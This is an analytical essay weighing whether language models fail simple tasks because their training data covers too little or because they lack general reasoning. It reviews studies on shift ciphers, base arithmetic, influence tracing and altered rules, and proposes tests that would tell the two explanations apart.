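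Models have since helped to solve long-open mathematical problems, whose solutions can't already have been in the training data. A defender of the template account can say that these solutions combine many known methods. But that is probably true of much human mathematics too, so the claim becomes much weaker once it allows new combinations. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as models for analogical reasoning*, also note evidence that models sometimes match people at finding the same structure in different domains, which is hard to do by retrieving the nearest example.

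A study that The Decoder reported in November 2025 offers some support for Ruthenis's contrast between models and people. Asked to design a health-care reform, one participant named a strategy, judged sources by their credibility and moved from the details to an overall assessment. DeepSeek-R1 broke the problem into parts but rarely changed its strategy or how it represented the problem. Across the study's tasks, people switched between representations more flexibly, while models tended to produce long, repetitive chains of reasoning. However, written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model computes or a person thinks.

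Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who works on common sense, say more specifically that language models lack world models, meaning internal representations of things and their relations that stay accurate as the situation changes. In one of Sotala's stories, for example, a character put an object in her jacket pocket and left the jacket in a closet. Later in the scene, Claude had her touch the object in her pocket, although it was still in the closet with the jacket. The vanishing puzzle pieces look like the same kind of failure, and so does advice to walk to a car wash while the car stays at home.

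Marcus (2022), in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, says an AI system needs long-term models of a changing world, stored in a memory it can reliably retrieve them from. He regards the failures of large models as evidence for this, though not proof. *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding*, published by Communications of the ACM in 2024, covered research that similarly concluded that even the best models of the time had no true model of the world and its rules, and so could fail unexpectedly on similar tasks.

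Models can now get around part of this problem by writing code. Readers of Sotala's post found that o1 and o3 solved the sliding puzzle by programming a breadth-first search, so the computer's memory kept exact track of the pieces. Marcus could reasonably take some credit for this, since he said in 2022 that using a language model as one component of a larger system, with a separate memory for symbolic statements, should count as a paradigm shift. But it also means that a weakness in the network itself need not limit the whole system, at least where a program can represent the situation, and nobody has an equally convenient program for tracking a character's jacket, age and legal powers.

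### How much practice people need

Ilya Sutskever bases his version of the argument more on how models learn than on particular mistakes. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, working through every problem and memorising every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate variations.

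Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such students have "it", which names the ability without explaining it. A defender of the coverage account would say that the second student already had years of varied experience, and that pretraining should give a model something comparable. Sutskever answers that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a pretrained model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make.

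Evolution may also give people a head start, which in Chollet's terms would be a difference in priors. Sutskever thinks this may well explain why people learn to see, move and drive so quickly, since their ancestors needed vision and movement for millions of years. But it doesn't explain well how people learn mathematics and programming, which are far too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He infers that people have a better way of learning than models do.

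This argument is good but not conclusive, because priors can help people learn new skills. Chollet lists several priors that people probably have from birth, including ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and space. A programmer who imagines data moving from one place to another may be using some of them.

James McClelland and others at Stanford took a more direct approach and gave people and language models the same new material in a simple task. People generalized from it robustly. Models that learned it through further training largely failed to generalize, and prior expectations influenced them more than they influenced people. The most successful people had worked out efficient ways to represent the material as they learned. When the models received the material in their prompt instead, they did as well as the people who hadn't formed such representations.

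This is better evidence for the missing-reasoning account than any list of strange answers, because the experimenters controlled what each side had to learn from. It also narrows the claim, because the same kind of model generalized badly when training changed its parameters and much better when the information was in its context. The model may therefore have some capacity for general reasoning but be poor at turning new experience into lasting knowledge it can apply elsewhere.

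Sutskever treats the two explanations as compatible. He suspects that labs unintentionally design RL tasks to resemble the tests they want to do well on, which would limit what the training covers. He thinks this, combined with weak generalization, could explain much of the gap between test scores and practical usefulness. He also wondered whether any given mistake might come from something that pretraining happened to support poorly.

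### What would count against the argument

Sotala wrote that if future models passed every test on his list, this would be "zero evidence" that they could reach AGI. His position is defensible for those particular tests, though it sounds like a refusal to be proved wrong.

Suppose a general reasoner would pass 98% of new simple tasks and a system that only fills in templates would pass 80%. These figures are invented to illustrate how strongly passes and failures count as evidence. The template system would fail 20% of the tasks and the general reasoner 2%, so one failure favours the template system by 10 to 1. One success favours the general reasoner only slightly, by 98 to 80, but ten successes in a row favour it by about 7.6 to 1. If the tasks are public and developers have trained on them, both systems might pass 98%, and success would then not help distinguish them.

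So Sotala can ignore success on his published puzzle but not a long run of successes on new ones. But his prediction about new tasks is vague. In the discussion below his post, he said he expected models to keep showing "puzzling deficiencies" in important tasks that nobody had specifically trained them to do. An example came up later in that discussion. When Claude Opus 4 checked whether a coach had kept each message to at most ten sentences, it repeatedly reported that messages with fewer than ten broke the rule. With so many people using these models, someone will always find an example like this, so the prediction could be true whether a system fails one new task in five or one in a million.

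Sotala's argument can't be refuted unless he specifies how often a new model should fail simple, unpublished tasks on its first attempt. He comes close to this when he says he would change his mind if scaling went back to improving generalization as fast as it once did. He had also noticed that newer models made fewer of these mistakes, and the discussion soon made him much less confident that the mistakes would persist with longer reasoning.

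Other proponents have been more specific. Ruthenis expected in March 2025 that longer reasoning wouldn't lead to AI "solving" mathematics, and wrote that if it did, the rest of the predictions might be invalid. Chollet said that rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3, his test built from unfamiliar games, would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best models scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mathematics isn't solved, but the evidence from both mathematics and ARC-AGI-3 is now much stronger against the view that models can't deal with novelty.

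Marcus promised in 2022 to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters' motives and tell people when to laugh. However, the model had to be a larger GPT-3 with no other changes. Today's models use reinforcement learning, long written reasoning and outside tools, so they wouldn't meet his condition even if they could do all of this.

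### People fail simple questions too

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, raised a different objection in the same exchange with Marcus. He asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had used to expose GPT-3's weaknesses. She got 73% right, and GPT-3 got 63%. Five-year-olds reason worse than adults, but nobody thinks they are missing a part of the brain. Alexander suggested that GPT-3 might likewise have a weak ability to reason rather than lack it altogether.

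Alexander also cited the Soviet psychologist Luria, who gave logic questions to Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are always white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what colour the bears there are, the man replied that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. Alexander concluded that people assemble logic from simpler pattern matching as they grow up, if their culture teaches abstract thought and they are paying attention. He thought a larger network was about as likely as not to do the same.

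One child's score proves little, and Luria's interview may reflect something other than ability. The man added that he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear there, which is a sensible rule about whom to trust. He was unused to accepting a premise for the sake of argument, which, if anything, looks like the human equivalent of a gap in training data.

Marcus replied that Luria's interviews matter only if the aim of AGI is to copy people exactly. People are bad at arithmetic, he argued, but making arithmetic errors doesn't make a machine intelligent. He made the same argument in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), writing that he had no interest in an AGI that couldn't do arithmetic. This is a fair point about what engineers should aim for, but it doesn't answer Alexander's question of whether human-like errors show that an ability is missing.

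Ruthenis's better answer concerns the pattern of errors. People are good in some domains and bad in others, but anyone who can do one task can usually do another that is very similar, whereas models succeed at one task and fail at a nearly identical one. The five-year-old is somewhat bad at everyday reasoning and can't do research mathematics at all, so her abilities are roughly in line with each other. A human counterpart to today's models would be a mathematician who produces original proofs but can't work out, even when paying attention, that the car has to come along.

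People transfer skills less well than this suggests. One commenter on Sotala's post pointed out that psychologists often find students failing to apply a puzzle's solution once the names and appearances change. Another reader tried the sliding puzzle without drawing pictures or copying text, to put himself in a model's position. He moved pieces into occupied squares, forgot a move he had made and confused the current position with the target. Some of the human advantage at this puzzle therefore comes from seeing the board and from a built-in sense that objects stay where they are. Chollet himself says, in his rules for a fair test, that a system without such priors starts at a disadvantage.

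But the reader noticed his mistakes, redrew the position when he got lost, and found a valid 15-move solution. Claude reported checking its work but left the illegal move in. This difference matters more than the mistakes themselves, though it comes from one careful person and one model that is now well out of date.

Someone who attributes the failures to gaps in training data can also question whether the tasks being compared are really similar. Driving to a car wash and walking to a coffee shop look to people like close variants of one decision, but the text about them may differ enormously in quantity and in the reasoning it spells out. If so, gaps in training data would explain the pattern Ruthenis describes. To choose between the explanations, researchers have to vary how much relevant training a model gets separately from how similar the tasks look to people.

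## Which observations would separate the two explanations

Both explanations predict that a model will be more accurate on tasks that appear more often in its training text, because a model without general reasoning also has to rely on whatever its training covered. Even a very strong correlation between frequency and accuracy therefore can't show which explanation is right. Kamath and colleagues' caption counts correctly predicted where image models would fail, but someone who thinks those models can't reason could have made the same prediction from the same counts.

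The accounts disagree about where the fault lies. On the coverage account, the model learns well enough but from incomplete material. If developers or users supply what is missing, the model should manage the task, along with other tasks that need the same thing. On the missing-reasoning account, the fault is in how the model learns and thinks, so the same help should work only on tasks that closely resemble it. This difference leads to different predictions in six tests:

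| Test | If coverage is too thin | If general reasoning is missing |
|---|---|---|
| State every rule the task needs in the prompt | Most failures disappear | Failures remain where the model has to combine the rules in an unfamiliar way |
| Vary a task's rarity and its number of steps independently | Rarity costs about the same share of accuracy at any length | The cost of rarity grows quickly with the number of steps |
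| Train on one task and test a related one | Improvement spreads to tasks that need the same missing piece | Improvement stays with tasks that look like the training examples |
| Count the examples needed to learn a new task | About as many as a person with the same background needs | Many more, even with the same background |
| Remove some knowledge and ask the model to derive it again | The model succeeds if it still has the premises and methods | The model fails once nothing close to the answer is left |
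| Reverse a familiar rule of thumb | The model adapts after a few examples or a statement of what has changed | The model keeps giving the usual answer, or reverses it everywhere |

Stating the rules is the easiest of these tests to run, but an added sentence might help just by drawing attention to part of the question. Li and colleagues controlled for this in their everyday scenarios by adding either a clause saying that the couch was too heavy to carry or a clause of similar length about its fabric. The difference between the two versions shows how much the information itself helps. Llama 4 Scout, which often missed requirements, was 16 percentage points more likely to choose correctly with the clause about weight than with the one about fabric. For the seven models that missed the fewest requirements, the gain was at most 7 points.

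A test that reverses a rule of thumb also needs a control, which Li and colleagues provide by pairing scenarios. Their score is the rate at which a model chooses the laborious option when it is necessary minus the rate when it isn't, so a model that always says "drive" scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, probably a slight overestimate because their agreement also determined which scenarios were included. DeepSeek R1 clearly overcorrected when told to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable. It began applying requirements that weren't there, and its score fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

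Comparing the number of examples a person and a model need is fair only if both start with similar background knowledge, which is hard to arrange. McClelland and others came closer by giving both the same new material.

The removal test is still mostly a proposal. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes making a model forget a theorem or algorithm together with its "forget-closure", meaning every paraphrase, supporting lemma and chain of reasoning that leads to it. The model then tries to rederive the result using only basic axioms and tools, and a proof checker or hidden tests check whether it has succeeded. Yang suggests starting with a mid-level theorem or a well-known algorithm for finding a string inside a longer text.

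Success would be strong evidence against the missing-reasoning account, provided that nothing leaked through. Researchers would have to check carefully for leaks, because a little further training or the right prompt can often restore what a model seemed to have forgotten. Failure would be much harder to interpret. Both accounts could explain it, because the forget-closure contains the intermediate results that a model needs according to the coverage account. The removal might also have damaged the model's general abilities, which Yang would check by testing the model on unrelated tasks.

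### A two-by-two example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the test that varies rarity and length. Suppose researchers build tasks from basic steps that a model gets right 99% of the time. Half the tasks are of a kind common in training text, and the other half are of a rare kind, although each of their steps is common. Some tasks take two steps and others take eight.

| | Common, 2 steps | Common, 8 steps | Rare, 2 steps | Rare, 8 steps |
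|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage account expects | 98% | 92% | 59% | 55% |
| Missing-reasoning account expects | 98% | 92% | 59% | 3% |
| A result that fits neither | 81% | 43% | 81% | 43% |

Under both explanations, the model should do well on common tasks, where it only has to follow a familiar procedure. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a two-step task 98% of the time and an eight-step task 92% of the time.

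Suppose the coverage account is right and the model correctly matches 60% of rare tasks to a procedure it has learned. On those tasks it carries out the procedure with its usual accuracy, so its overall score is 0.6 × 0.98 = 59% on short rare tasks and 0.6 × 0.92 = 55% on long ones.

If the model lacks general reasoning, it has no procedure to follow in a rare task and has to work out how each step leads to the next. Suppose it gets each of these links right 60% of the time. A two-step task has one link, so the score is again 59%. An eight-step task has seven links, and 0.6⁷ is 0.028, which leaves a score of about 3%.

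A researcher who tested only short tasks would get the same result under both accounts. The long, rare tasks separate them.

In the last row of the table, rarity makes no difference, but accuracy roughly halves as the number of steps rises from two to eight. A model that gets one step in ten wrong, whatever the task, would produce these scores. Neither explanation predicts them, so a researcher who saw them should look for a cause that depends on length, such as too little computation.

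Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) ran a test like this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, using shift ciphers, which move each letter forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common online, because forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. It also takes the most steps to undo. The alphabet wraps around, so you can undo a shift of 25 by moving one letter forward, but a shift of 13 takes 13 moves in either direction.

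This makes the shift of 13 very informative. A model that works through the alphabet and sometimes makes mistakes should be least accurate there, while one that has memorised common ciphers should be most accurate. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed signs of both. Their accuracy generally fell as the number of moves grew, but jumped at 13. Those models are now old, but the same test would work on any model that still makes mistakes on the task.

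### Four meanings of "coverage"

The invented example assumed that the rare tasks were rare in one particular way. Someone who blames thin coverage could mean any of four things:

- **Facts:** the training data rarely says that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.
- **Basic steps:** it has few examples of anyone checking whether an object has to come along on a trip.
- **Combinations:** it has examples of that check and of choosing between walking and driving, but rarely of both together.
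- **Settings:** it has the whole line of reasoning, but in logic puzzles and not in casual requests for advice.

In the invented test, all the facts and basic steps were common. The four versions of the coverage account therefore expect different scores on the rare tasks:

| What training covered too thinly | Rare, 2 steps | Rare, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 98% | 92% |
| Basic steps | 98% | 92% |
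| Combinations | 59% | 3% |
| Settings | 59% | 55% |

Scores of 59% and 55% would count against missing facts as the cause of the failures, but they are what we would expect if unfamiliar settings were the cause. Scores of 59% and 3% fit the combinations version of the training-data explanation and the missing-reasoning explanation equally well.

That overlap would remain in a better test. A thousand basic steps can form a million ordered pairs and 10²⁴ sequences of eight, so no training data could include more than a tiny fraction of the long sequences. Whether a model handles most new sequences therefore shows whether it has a general way of combining steps. If it fails at most of them, saying that the data lacked those combinations means almost the same as saying that the model can't combine steps by itself. The two sides can still disagree about how many combinations a model must be trained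 on before it can handle the rest, which researchers can measure by training models on some combinations and testing them on others.

The settings version is easier to test because researchers can keep the task the same and change how they present it. When Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 decode the ciphers one letter at a time, it averaged 32% accuracy. When they gave it an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, its score was nearly perfect. GPT-4 could clearly do and combine the steps, so a supporter of the coverage account can attribute the failure to the setting. A supporter of the missing-reasoning account can answer that a general reasoner would have turned the letters into numbers. GPT-4's accuracy improved when the researchers told it to do that, but was still highest at the familiar shift of 13.

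### Other causes of failure

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) counts any response that departs significantly from the expected logic, relevance or facts as a reasoning failure. That definition works for collecting examples, but such a response can have causes that have little to do with either explanation, and a good test has to rule out at least five of them.

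#### How the model splits text into tokens

Models process text as tokens, chunks that often contain several characters. Llama 3.1 splits long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. People group from the right, so each group covers the same place values in every number. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, regrouped the digits from the right without further training. Accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, so the left-to-right grouping had caused more than half of the errors.

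However, tokens explain fewer errors than people often claim. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) found that errors in counting letters were only weakly related to how a word was split into tokens, even though this is the usual explanation for models miscounting the letters in "strawberry". The length of the word and the number of letters to count mattered more. Tokens did seem to matter when a model had to locate a letter within a word, because accuracy fell as the token containing that letter got longer. The study tested models up to GPT-4o.

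*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tests whether the number of tokens makes it hard to count the items in a list. If it did, random strings should be the hardest items to count, since they take about four times as many tokens. But every model in the study counted random strings more accurately than the comparison items.

#### Weak perception of images

In Chollet's ARC puzzles, the solver sees coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into another. Wang, Huang and colleagues suspected in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) that models often failed at similar puzzles because they misread the pictures. They had GPT-4o describe each picture separately, so that no description could give away the rule, and then solve the puzzle with the help of the descriptions. Its success rate on a simplified version of ARC rose from 8% to 20%. On a different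 set of puzzles, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5 solved 22% without descriptions and 82.5% with GPT-4o's descriptions.

Wang and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's 44 failures on a sample of the simplified ARC puzzles and attributed 39 to perception. This probably overstates the role of perception, because they assigned each failure to its earliest mistake, and a model that misread a grid might also have missed the rule. GPT-4o still failed four puzzles in five when given the descriptions. But researchers who use picture puzzles as evidence about reasoning should also test the model on a text version.

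#### Ambiguous wording

Sometimes the answer key is wrong or incomplete. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit several clues. Two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Sol, each gave three answers that the researchers first marked wrong and later accepted as valid alternatives. The best human tester gave one. This matters most for strong models, because they make few real mistakes, so errors in the key can account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

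Some failures remain even after correcting faulty test questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) revised questions from fifteen popular tests to remove wrong labels and ambiguity. The leading models of early 2025 still failed some elementary-school word problems.

#### Too little computation

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and told them which words to look up and whose numbers to add. The prompt contained all the facts and the whole plan, so the models only had to carry it out. When they had to answer immediately, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add the numbers for more than about six words. DeepSeek-R1, the version of DeepSeek-V3 that reasons in writing before it answers, managed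 over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

Small differences in per-step reliability also produce large differences in how many steps a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it has an even chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. In practice, the chance of a mistake isn't constant. Without written reasoning, models became more likely to make a mistake when their earlier answers contained mistakes, and making the models larger didn't fix this. A model that fails at step 100 may therefore still have the reasoning ability the task requires. To rule out accumulated mistakes as the cause, researchers should keep the tasks short or let the model write out its work.

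#### Knowledge that the model has but doesn't use

A model may have stored the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article text up to the point where the fact appeared and checking whether it could supply what came next. To test whether it could use the fact, they asked four questions about it, two in each direction (in the Oasis example, from band to club and from club to band). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning the models failed to recall 25–33%. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

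For the leading models, obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. So a model that is less accurate on rare facts may still have stored them. This counts against the facts version of the coverage account but not the settings version, since recall got worse as the questions moved away from the form in which the fact appeared in training. *BrainBench* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis for questions like the car wash, where models averaged 40%, but bases it on an interpretation of their wrong answers rather than a separate measurement.

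### What each side should commit to in advance

Either side can explain away almost any result afterwards, so both need to say beforehand which results would count against them.

A supporter of the coverage account should choose one of the four meanings and keep to it. They should also say which body of text they will count examples in and how similar an example has to be to count. Prabhakar and colleagues, for instance, used counts of each cipher from a large public collection of web text, because OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4's training data. The supporter should then predict which tasks the model will fail, how many new examples will fix those failures, and which other tasks should improve as a result. If the model still fails after training on that many examples, the supporter should accept that the prediction was wrong and not propose a narrower gap.

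A supporter of the missing-reasoning account should predict how often the model will fail new tasks of a stated kind, and say whether it may use written reasoning or run code. These conditions can decide the result, as they did with Sotala's sliding puzzle. The supporter should also test people on the same questions in the same format, and say how many examples a general reasoner may see before answering, because "little experience" could mean three examples or three thousand.

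Both sides need questions that developers haven't had a chance to train on. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models in November 2025 correctly counted the letters in "strawberry", but that slight changes, such as adding an extra R to the word, could still make them answer incorrectly. It also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the original question.

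Li and colleagues' study is a good example of committing to methods in advance. The researchers decided how to select scenarios before any model had seen them, and recorded a digital fingerprint of each batch so that nobody could change a question unnoticed. They also registered their analysis, including which comparisons would count as tests and which as exploration. When human raters found the scenarios less natural than expected, the researchers lowered the required naturalness score from 4 to 3 out of 5 and logged the change. But their registered predictions covered how to score models and whether certain prompts help, not why models fail, so supporters of either explanation can still cite the results as evidence for it.

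## Accuracy on common, rare and altered problems

A person who can multiply 23 by 18 can also multiply 24 by 18, even if they have seen one of these numbers far more often than the other. In the early 2020s, researchers began testing whether this is also true of language models. At first they mainly compared accuracy on common and rare problems. Later they changed the rules, numbers or wording of problems that models solved well.

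### Common and rare numbers

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. The model's training text is public, so they could count how often each number appeared in it. They showed the model two solved multiplications and asked it to solve a third, in which the first number was below 100 and the second was at most 50. The model got 36% right overall. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of first numbers than on the rarest tenth.

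Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in the training text, but the model had seen fewer examples of their products. When Razeghi and colleagues instead ranked questions by how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer, the accuracy gap grew to 89.9 points. A model that partly remembers which products go with which numbers would show this pattern.

The gap was much smaller for addition, at 16.8 points, and the model got 88% of additions right. For converting decades to years, the gap disappeared once the prompt included eight examples. Putting a zero on the end converts any number of decades to years, so a model that has found this rule gains nothing from having seen a particular number often. The size of the gap may therefore be a rough sign of whether a model has a general method for a task or remembers individual cases.

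Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency caused the errors. Common numbers are often small or round, which also makes them easier to multiply. For the questions about decades, they say they may have counted the wrong thing.

### Common and rare tasks

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison from numbers to whole tasks. They argued that a system trained to predict internet text should do worse on tasks that rarely appear in that text, even when those tasks are no more complicated than common ones.

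The clearest result came from shift ciphers, the letter-shifting codes that Prabhakar and colleagues also used. McCoy and colleagues told GPT-4 which shift to undo and gave it one example. It decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. GPT-4 decoded "Ygnn, kh vjga fqp'v eqog, uq dg kv" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it" instead of "Well, if they don't come, so be it". The three most common shifts in a large sample of web text are 13, one (the obvious choice for explaining the idea) and three (which Julius Caesar used). GPT-4 scored at least 50% on those three and below 3% on the other 22.

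Other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

To check whether reverse alphabetical order is simply harder than alphabetical order, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 sort numbers. Ascending and descending order appear about equally often in web text, and GPT-4 handled them about equally well, scoring 82% on one and 80% on the other.

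They also predicted that models would be drawn towards ordinary sentences, even in a task that leaves no room for choice. Decoding a message amounts to finding the sentence that maximises

P(coded text | sentence) × P(sentence).

Only one sentence fits the coded text in a shift cipher, so it shouldn't matter how ordinary that sentence is. But if the model is unsure of a few letters, several sentences seem possible, and it tends to choose the most ordinary one. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of the least probable ones, which were scrambled lists of words. When the right answer began "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", GPT-4 replaced "Annathon" with "Annabeth" and "Copyright" with "Prophetic".

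GPT-4 answered these questions without being told to reason step by step. McCoy and colleagues accept that better prompts would have raised its scores. They claim only that rare tasks are harder for such models, and say the models may still be capable of them.

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Most of the difference between common and rare tasks had gone. The model scored 100% at joining the first letters of words, the common task, and 99.9% at joining the second letters, the rare one. But its accuracy still depended on how probable the correct answer was, ranging on ciphers from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable.

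Some of the difference in accuracy between tasks returned when the tasks were made harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that sorting depended on later letters, o1-preview again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. It also wrote much longer reasoning for acronyms made from second letters than for those made from first letters, although it got nearly all of both right. So one task can be harder than another for a strong model even when it scores equally on both.

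Both explanations predict these accuracy gaps, so the fact that the gaps have shrunk is more informative than their existence. Acronyms made from the second letter of each word presumably stayed rare on the internet between 2023 and 2024, yet o1-preview could make them. This counts against the idea that a model needs many examples of each variant. However, OpenAI hasn't said what problems it used to train o1-preview, and they may have included puzzles of this kind.

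### Tracing answers back to documents

Frequency counts also don't show whether a model stores answers from its training text or learns a method and applies it. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to find out by tracing a model's answers back to the training documents that made those answers more likely.

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take too much computation, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect. Their method compares the direction in which training on a document moves the model's parameters with the direction that would make a particular answer more probable. If the two align, the document has a positive influence on that answer. The calculation also corrects for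 how changing one parameter alters the effect of changing others. With billions of parameters, this correction is approximate.

They applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to 5 million documents sampled from the models' training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved tasks such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a simple equation. Ruis and colleagues used only types of reasoning question that the model already answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

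They then looked for each answer in the 500 most influential documents:

| Model | Factual answers found | Reasoning answers found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues counted a reasoning answer as found even if its steps were spread over several documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents elsewhere in the sample that contained steps of the answer, but those documents had little influence.

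The influential documents for reasoning questions often demonstrated a method. For the slope questions, they included code and textbook exercises that divide the difference in height by the difference in horizontal position. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Factual questions mostly lacked this overlap, because a document that contains one fact rarely helps with a question about another.

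Ruis and colleagues checked whether the overlap came only from similar wording. They repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and most of the overlap disappeared.

Ruis and colleagues searched only 5 million documents, a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the exact answers. The researchers think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the documents they did find were relevant, which supports their view. They also ignored the later training that taught the models to follow instructions.

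If documents teach methods, the coverage account implies that models need less data, since developers don't have to include every pair of points to teach slopes. The account also becomes more specific, because models should fail at tasks whose methods people rarely write down, such as everyday errands.

The result is harder to reconcile with the strong version of the missing-reasoning account, in which a model finds the closest solved problem and adjusts it. Applying one method to new numbers is a modest kind of general reasoning. But the overlap was mostly confined to questions of the same type, and documents that helped with slopes usually didn't help in the same way with equations. Because Ruis and colleagues chose tasks the models could already do, their study can't show what happens when no document demonstrates the method.

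### Changing the rules

A model that has learned a method should still be able to use it after a rule changes. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested this with eleven tasks. For example, they had models run programs in a made-up version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

In the simplest task, models added two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. In ordinary base-10 arithmetic, you carry when a column reaches ten, but base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so you carry at nine. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9. The right-hand column, 7 + 2, makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. The left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again.

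GPT-4 and three other models of the time consistently did worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. In some arithmetic cases, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Wu and colleagues also asked easier questions, such as which number comes after a given one in base 9, to check whether the models had understood the changed rules. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding the rules can't explain most of its failures.

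Familiarity mattered here too, as the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base 10 and the others, but the improvement levelled off, and a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16. By the criterion that a model lacking only training data should adapt after a few examples, this result supports the missing-reasoning explanation, at least for GPT-4.

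Wu and colleagues also lengthened the numbers from two digits to four, and GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases. The missing-reasoning account predicts that rarity will reduce accuracy more on longer problems if the basic steps are common, but in base 9 even the single-column sums are rare. Poor coverage of these basic steps would produce the same pattern. For example, a model that gets 99% of columns right in base 10 and 80% in base 9 would solve 98% of two-digit and 96% of four-digit sums in base 10, but 64% and 41% in base 9.

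*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by changing the rules of a task that needs only counting. Its main test is a football shoot-out in which two teams take five shots each. Normally a team gets a point for each shot that hits the net. In one altered version it gets a point for each miss, and the team with the most points still wins. So if Team A hits the net three times and Team B once, Team B wins by four points to two. The model reads the rules and a commentary on every shot, writes out its reasoning and names the winner. Another version also swaps the objects, so that the teams shoot a net at a ball.

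| Model | Ordinary rules | Misses score | Misses score, ball and net swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 91% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 94% | 89% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 81% | 48% | 55% |

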